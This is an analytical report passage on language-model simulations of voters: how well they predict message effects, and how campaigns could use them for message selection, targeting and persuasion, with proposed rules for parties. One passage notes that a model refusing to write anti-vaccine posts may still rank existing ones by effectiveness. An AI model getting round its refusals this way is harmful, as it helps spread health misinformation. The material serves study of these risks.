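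Aaru also tried to simulate Donald Trump and Jerome Powell individually and could not predict their behaviour accurately, despite having decades of their public statements to draw on. Errors in simulating individuals can cancel out across a large electorate, but not when one person makes the decision.

### Predicting what a message will do

To measure a message's effect, researchers randomly divide people into a treatment group, which sees the message, and a control group, which does not. Both groups answer the same question, and the treatment effect is the difference between their averages:

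effect = average answer with the message − average answer without it

In a simulation, the model answers as some personas with the message in the prompt and as others without it. The estimated effect of the message is the difference between the two groups' answers, as in an experiment with people.

In a 2026 *Nature* article, a team led by the Harvard psychologist Ashwini Ashokkumar used GPT-4 to simulate responses to 70 preregistered survey experiments on representative American samples, with 469 effects and 119,330 participants. The predicted effects correlated strongly with the actual ones. *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, a 2024 working paper by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues on an earlier version of the collection, reported a correlation of 0.85, and 0.90 for unpublished studies that could not have been in the training data. The *Nature*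 article also found that correlations stayed high for studies that weren't public before GPT-4's training data ended, so memory of the results can't explain the model's success, though it could in a test on a past election.

GPT-4's predictions were about as accurate as the pooled forecasts of human participants. In an account of the study, Bickley, a researcher at Queensland University of Technology, writes that combining GPT-4's predictions with human ones was more accurate than using either alone. Bickley also reports that the effects GPT-4 predicted were typically about twice as large as the real ones.

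Suppose message A raises support for a candidate by 3 percentage points and message B raises it by 1, but a simulation predicts 6 and 2. The campaign correctly chooses A and spends $60,000 showing it to 100,000 people. It expects 6,000 new supporters at $10 each but gets 3,000 at $20 each. If canvassing would have won supporters at $15 each, the campaign chose the better message but should have spent the money on canvassing instead.

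A correlation does not reveal this error, because it stays the same when every prediction is doubled. It can also make a model look more accurate than it is when the experiments cover very different subjects. Some subjects produce much larger effects than others, and predicting which ones do is easier than ranking ten similar advertisements. Ashokkumar and colleagues' second collection is closer to a campaign's task. It contains 606 effects from 15 megastudies (large studies that each test many interventions at once). Correlations in this collection were lower, but still comparable to those of pooled expert forecasts.

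The team also tested whether GPT-4 could identify social media posts likely to reduce people's intention to get a COVID vaccine. As Bickley points out, a model that refuses to write such posts may still help someone choose the most effective ones from an existing set. Safeguards that only block requests to write harmful messages would not prevent this.

### Realistic answers, wrong effects

A campaign testing a new message doesn't know its real effect, so it may instead check whether the simulated voters answer ordinary questions realistically. In *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, Li and Ji (2026) tested whether that check works.

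| | Average without message | Average with message | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 50 | 52 | 2 |
| Simulation 1 | 60 | 62 | 2 |
| Simulation 2 | 49 | 55 | 6 |

Simulation 1 is wrong by 10 points in both groups, but the errors cancel, so it estimates the effect correctly. Simulation 2 has more realistic averages but estimates an effect three times the actual size.

Li and Ji used an experiment in which 59,508 people in 62 countries received one of 11 climate messages or exercises, or none. The experiment measured their belief in climate change, their support for climate policies, and their climate action, which meant working on a task to have up to eight trees planted. Li and Ji had three small models, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3 Haiku, simulate each participant, and compared the results with those of two simple regressions that used the same facts about the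 participants.

The models' predictions of individual answers were off by 24.3 to 26.1 points on a scale from 0 to 100, and the regressions' by 23.0 to 23.7. The models' average error was 1.07 times that of the regressions. For treatment effects, the models were off by 8.7 to 9.4 points and the regressions by 4.3 to 4.4, a ratio of 2.10. Both kinds of error were largest for action. The regressions had an advantage because Li and Ji fitted them to real outcomes, which a campaign would not have before testing its message. Even so, the comparison shows that models can predict individual answers almost as accurately as regressions but be much less accurate about treatment effects.

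Choosing the prompt that gave the most realistic answers could make predictions of treatment effects less accurate. Li and Ji tested several prompts on the control group alone, as a campaign would have to do before running an experiment. The prompt that produced the most realistic answers also included the real answers of six similar participants. It increased the error in treatment effects in eight of nine combinations of model and outcome. For the action outcome, Claude's error rose from 8.4 to 44.2 points. A different prompt, which had the model reason from a person's values to their beliefs and then to their behaviour, reduced the error in eight of the nine combinations, but choosing prompts by realism would not reliably have selected it.

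The models also overstated the link between opinion and behaviour. The correlation between believing in climate change and acting on it was only 0.11 among real participants, but 0.39 in GPT-4o-mini's estimates with the basic prompt. When Li and Ji edited three of the interventions to remove or reverse their persuasive force, the model's estimates for belief and policy support generally moved in the expected direction, but its estimates for action followed no consistent pattern. This matters for elections because a message that changes someone's opinion may not change whether or how they vote.

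### Do the two studies conflict?

Much of the apparent conflict arises because the studies define success differently. Ashokkumar and colleagues emphasise correlation, while Li and Ji measure the distance between predicted and real effects. If a model predicts double the real effect every time, its correlation is perfect, but each prediction is off by the full size of the real effect, the same error as predicting no effect. In the example with messages A and B, the simulation and a prediction of no effect both miss by an average of 2 points, but only the simulation identifies the better message.

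The studies also differ in their models, countries and outcomes. GPT-4 was a leading model when it came out, whereas Li and Ji used small models and acknowledge that larger or newer ones might do better. Most of Ashokkumar and colleagues' evidence concerns Americans' survey answers. Large, recent models can also exaggerate effects. Park and colleagues' simulations with Claude Opus 5.5 inflated them by far more than twofold, so a campaign can't correct for exaggeration by halving every simulated effect.

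Some of Li and Ji's results are also less conclusive than they look. They found a correlation of only 0.10 between errors in answers and errors in effects across countries, but their data contain an average of only about 80 people for each intervention in each country. If answers have a standard deviation of 25 points, the measured effect in such a group has a standard error of about 4 points, so even a perfect prediction would appear to miss by about 3 points. Random error of this size makes any ranking of countries less reliable. The twofold gap with the regressions is stronger evidence, because Li and Ji tested both methods against the same noisy results.

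Other experiments also suggest that broad effects are easier to predict than differences between situations or people. *The AI interviewer* summarises a replication of 154 psychology experiments in which GPT-4 recovered 76 percent of main effects but only 47 percent of interactions, where the effect of one factor depends on another. A campaign would need to predict interactions to know which message works best on which voters.

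Li and Ji recommend using simulated effects to screen and rank ideas before testing them on people, and calibrating the effect sizes against real experiments where these exist. Training on past experiments may also help. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues trained models on 2.9 million responses from 210 experiments. In studies left out of the training set, their best model's predictions aligned 36 percent better with the distribution of human answers. This makes the simulated answers more realistic, but Li and Ji's results mean that researchers would still have to check the predicted effects separately.

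## What simulated voters add to political influence

The concern is that a simulation lets a campaign, a lobby group or a foreign government test many messages in private, keep the ones that work on each group of voters, and send each group its own. The team that introduced silicon sampling warned in its original paper that models that reproduce human responses this closely, combined with other advances, could help people target groups for misinformation, manipulation and fraud. It also expected that private actors "will inevitably employ these models for less noble ends".

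Simulating voters increases an actor's influence only if it improves on what that actor could already do. Campaigns had polls, focus groups and online ad tests long before language models, and a chatbot can write a persuasive message without simulating voters.

### Choosing the message

Besides saving time and money, simulation is more private than these older methods. A focus group shows an unreleased message to strangers, who may object to it or talk to a reporter, and an online test may show it to thousands. Citing the British Labour Party's experience, Novelli and colleagues note that party factions may also leak focus-group findings or use them selectively. A simulated test has no participants who could complain, which also removes a check on messages that ordinary people would find repellent.

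The low cost matters mostly because it allows more attempts. Suppose a campaign writes N messages whose real effects vary with a standard deviation of σ, and picks the one with the best predicted effect. If predicted and real effects have a correlation of r and both are normally distributed, the chosen message beats an average one by

gain = r · σ · m(N)

on average, where m(N) is the expected highest value among N draws from a standard normal distribution. It is about 1.54 for 10 draws and 2.51 for 100. The table applies the formula to an invented campaign where σ is 1 percentage point. In the last row, r is below 1 because of the noise in measuring each message on 1,000 people, whose answers have a standard deviation of 25 points.

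| How the campaign chooses | Messages | r | Gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 10 | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| Simulation | 100 | 0.50 | 1.25 |
| Weaker simulation | 100 | 0.25 | 0.63 |
| Test on 10,000 real people | 10 | 0.78 | 1.21 |

A mediocre simulation of 100 messages does about as well here as a real test of ten, and saves 10,000 interviews. But going from 10 messages to 100 adds only half a point, and halving the correlation r loses more than that. The benefit therefore depends heavily on how well a simulation can rank similar messages on one subject. The high correlations Ashokkumar and colleagues found don't establish this, because they span varied experiments.

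One experiment with real people comes close to this procedure, though it used a trained predictor instead of simulated voters. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 models argue with 76,977 UK adults about political issues. The team trained a model on 56,283 further conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's opinion. At every turn, this predictor chose one of at least 12 candidate replies.

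Choosing replies this way made two open models 2.32 percentage points more persuasive on average, but leading companies' models only 0.63 points. The team suggests that the companies' models gave more consistent replies (a smaller σ in the formula), which left the predictor less to choose from. Picking messages by their predicted effect can therefore work on real people, but it is unclear whether a silicon sample could do the picking, because this predictor had learned from tens of thousands of real reactions.

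### Matching messages to people

A campaign that tailors its message to different groups needs to know how the groups differ and how much people differ within each one. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (Bang, Kim and Min, 2026) compared simulated and real answers to three American surveys. Party identification explained 2.5 to 7.6 times as much of the variation in the simulated answers as in the real ones. GPT-6.1-Sol, the only frontier model tested, was the most extreme, and the spread of opinion within its simulated parties was less than half the human level. A campaign relying on such a sample would see too little disagreement within each party, and so little reason to vary its message among that party's voters.

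The usual ways of making simulated voters more varied, such as telling the model to avoid stereotypes or giving it longer backstories, worked mainly by making each simulated person answer more randomly. Bang and colleagues did better by giving every persona a level of political engagement, a set of values and some stable disagreements with its party. But they drew these traits at random, so although the simulated group is more lifelike, it doesn't show which real voters hold which views.

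To target individual voters with simulations, a campaign needs data about each of them. In Park and colleagues' study, predictions based on demographics were barely more accurate than guessing the most common answer, and much better predictions required long interviews or earlier survey answers. Access to personal data may therefore limit targeting more than the model does.

Experiments have so far found little benefit from targeting messages. In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024), GPT-4 wrote 200-word messages on four policy issues. Some readers got a message tailored to their own demographic and political attributes, some got one tailored to the wrong attributes, and some got an untargeted one.

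| Message | Average effect, in points |
|---|---|
| Untargeted | 6.20 |
| Tailored to the reader | 4.83 |
| Tailored to the wrong attributes | 3.12 |

The difference between the first two rows could easily be due to chance. But the wrongly tailored messages did significantly worse than the untargeted ones, so a campaign that misjudges its audience may do better not to tailor its messages. Tailoring to nine attributes worked no better than tailoring to one.

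Hackenburg and Margetts offer several explanations. Tailoring may be a weak strategy, or GPT-4 may not have known what each group thinks, or it may have reduced each group to its most common view. The last two are also faults of simulated samples, and if they explain the result, better simulation would make targeting more effective. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024), Hackenburg and Margetts agree with their critics that the result is not conclusive, and say they expect future experiments to find some advantage to targeting.

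Later evidence suggests that personalised messages are more persuasive, but only slightly. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that microtargeted messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. The 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues were much larger and could detect smaller differences. In them, personalisation added 0.43 points on average, and no method added more than 1 point, even though the models received each participant's initial opinion and the reasons for it. By comparison, telling a model to fill its argument with facts and evidence added 2.29 points over a basic instruction to persuade.

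The microtargeting experiments fixed the issue in advance and varied the argument. A campaign also has to decide which issue to raise with which voters, and which voters not to contact. Simulation might help more with those decisions than with wording, but the experiments did not measure that.

### Delivering the message

Chatbots persuade well once a conversation has started. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with several kinds of human persuader in 18,978 conversations. On UK policy questions, AI moved opinion 4.6 points more than elite debaters. The debaters, four of them world champions, had chosen the issues and done about eight hours of paid research. AI was also more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for Save the Children.

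The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it wrote. Its replies averaged 294 words and began almost at once, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When limited to human length and speed, the AI only tied with debaters who had received extra coaching. This suggests that it won by supplying more information rather than by having a better model of the voter.

*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports that AI persuasion had sizable effects on political behaviour. In 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, 36 to 42 percent of GPT-4o's effect on opinions remained a month later.

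Few voters consult a chatbot about an election on their own. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) cites a Pew survey in which only 8 percent of US adults had used one for information about the 2026 election. But campaigns can use AI to contact voters directly. *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (CBS News, 2026) describes AI agents that hold thousands of text conversations a day for a campaign, record what voters care about and sometimes try to change their minds. These conversations also provide individual opinions, which personas based on demographics lack, so a campaign could use them to improve its simulations.

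This evidence about AI persuasion shows that an actor can have a large effect on people in conversation without simulating anyone first, but it doesn't show how much a simulation would add.

### Campaign use, old and new

Attempts to simulate voters are older than language models. The historian Jill Lepore recounts in *We Don't Want the Program* (Bunk) that Ed Greenfield, an advertising man, founded the Simulmatics Corporation in 1959. According to Penguin Random House's summary of *SimPolitics*, programmers, consultants and academics built simulations from the 1960s to the late 1980s to win campaigns and predict coups. McKelvey (2026), in *SimPolitics*, tells this history partly to temper the grand claims made for computers in politics. Rorotoko, the website that published McKelvey's account, says more bluntly that databases and direct mail changed American politics, rather than grand simulations.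 This history is a good reason to doubt today's sales pitches, although language models, unlike the early simulations, can also write the messages and talk to the voters.

According to Research Live's *A new lens*, the polling company Ipsos built AI personas during the UK's 2024 general election to study undecided voters in seats that were too close to call. Simulations tend to predict this group badly. Ipsos' *Marginal Moments* reports that after reading statements by local candidates, four out of five personas preferred a candidate from a party they had not preferred before. Real voters are probably not swayed this easily, so the result looks like another case of simulations exaggerating the effect of a message. Ipsos cautions that its personas cannot fully replicate human decisions, and recommends them mainly for early creative work.

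Simulated voters also have harmless uses. Harvard's Ash Center points out that a simulation can answer questions nobody has posted about, cover groups too small to poll and respond to follow-up questions immediately. Before printing a slogan, a candidate with no research budget might learn that it offends people. Novelli and colleagues accept that parties with no tradition of qualitative research could benefit on balance.

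The cheapest simulations are the least reliable. Novelli and colleagues warn that only well-funded parties may be able to afford digital twins built from detailed personal data, so the technology could widen the gap between rich and poor campaigns. If a group is too small to poll, a campaign has little to check the group's simulated answers against.

### Conditions for parties

Novelli and colleagues propose rules for when a party may rely on a simulated focus group. Under these rules, the evidence a party needs depends on what it wants to learn and how much harm a wrong answer would do.

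| Purpose | What the party needs |
|---|---|
| Brainstorming inside the party | Prompted personas are enough |
| Limited, reversible decisions, such as allocating resources | Personas built from data on real voters, with a check against real people |
| Paid advertising and targeting | A check against real people before relying on the simulation at all, and tests on real people before release |
| Understanding how voters form their views together | A human focus group, whatever the stakes |

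The last row reflects a limit of simulated groups. Models tend to agree with one another, drift out of their assigned roles and lose minority views, so a simulated group cannot show how an argument develops among real people. Interviewed in *Here Come the Synthetic Voters* (Karpas, 2026), Novelli adds that models are poor at reproducing outliers, who matter in politics because they influence other people.

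For high-stakes uses, Novelli and colleagues also want outside audits and want the people who commission a simulation to be separate from those who interpret it. They would ban three uses: simulating another party's voters to design attacks on that party, using personas to refine messages that discourage targeted groups from voting, and optimising disinformation. They concede that these bans would need enforcement. The first would be especially hard to police, because a campaign that hopes to win over another party's voters could run the same simulation as one planning an attack. Bode and Groome report that no federal law governs the use of AI in American elections, which leaves such rules to the states and the parties.

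### Simulated opinion in place of real opinion

Simulated voters can also do harm without persuading anyone, if people mistake their answers for public opinion. Jennifer Stromer-Galley, who studies campaign technology at Syracuse University, told Karpas she worries that leaders will ask AI what the public thinks and then reflect the answer back to the public. Leaders help set the political agenda, so a simulated majority could shape the debate that real voters hear.

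This could happen without any intent to deceive. Allen Porter, in Campaigns & Elections' *Synthetic Voters Aren’t Voters* (2026), imagines a campaign manager who asks a model on the morning after a debate what undecided voters now think. The model gives a convincing answer within minutes, but the answer doesn't come from real voters. Porter argues that plausible answers are more dangerous than ridiculous ones because nobody feels the need to check them. Novelli and colleagues expect reliance on simulated voters to weaken parties over time, because staff who rarely listen to real voters get worse at telling polite agreement from real enthusiasm and cannot relearn this in the middle of an electoral crisis. They therefore ask parties to label simulated results clearly in internal reports and never to present them to outsiders as genuine public opinion.

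Some people do use invented voters to deceive. The British fact-checking organisation Full Fact examined a video that circulated on Facebook before the UK elections of May 2026, in which a presenter asks people on the street how they will vote. AI generated all of these people, and all but one say they will vote for Reform UK. An invented poll could be harder to expose than an invented video, since a table of percentages contains no faces or voices to inspect.

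AI-generated answers can also get into real polls. Digital Watch's *Poll manipulation by AI threatens democratic accuracy, according to a new study* describes research from Dartmouth in which such answers passed survey quality checks. A few dozen of them would have reversed the expected outcome in several major polls before the 2024 US election. Fake answers in surveys would also damage simulations that depend on them.

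Testing models before release would do little about this kind of harm. Shevlane and colleagues exclude "structural risks" from their proposals because these risks depend heavily on how AI interacts with wider social and political forces.

### Planning against opponents

Shevlane and colleagues' definition of political strategy capability includes both modelling a population and planning among several actors. Studies of simulated voters do not test the planning. Suppose that message A would raise a candidate's support by 3 points and message B by 2, but the opponent's reply would take away 4 points after A and 1 after B. In a simulation that includes only the candidate's message, A does better. A strategist who expects the reply chooses B, for a net gain of 1 point instead of a net loss of 1.

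A campaign can also simulate an opponent's reply, and Novelli and colleagues recommend simulation for this kind of stress test. But someone first has to work out which reply the opponent will choose and how journalists, donors and possible allies will respond to it. Aaru's failure to simulate Donald Trump and Jerome Powell suggests that this can be hard.

A model that plans poorly could still be unsafe. Shevlane and colleagues point out that a user or another AI system can sometimes supply a capability that a model lacks. An experienced campaign team could do its own planning and use the model only to predict voters. Shevlane and colleagues also list persuasion and manipulation separately from political strategy. A developer that tests only whether its model can change minds in conversation would learn little about whether the model can work out which groups a campaign should approach, what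 its rivals will do and when it should act.
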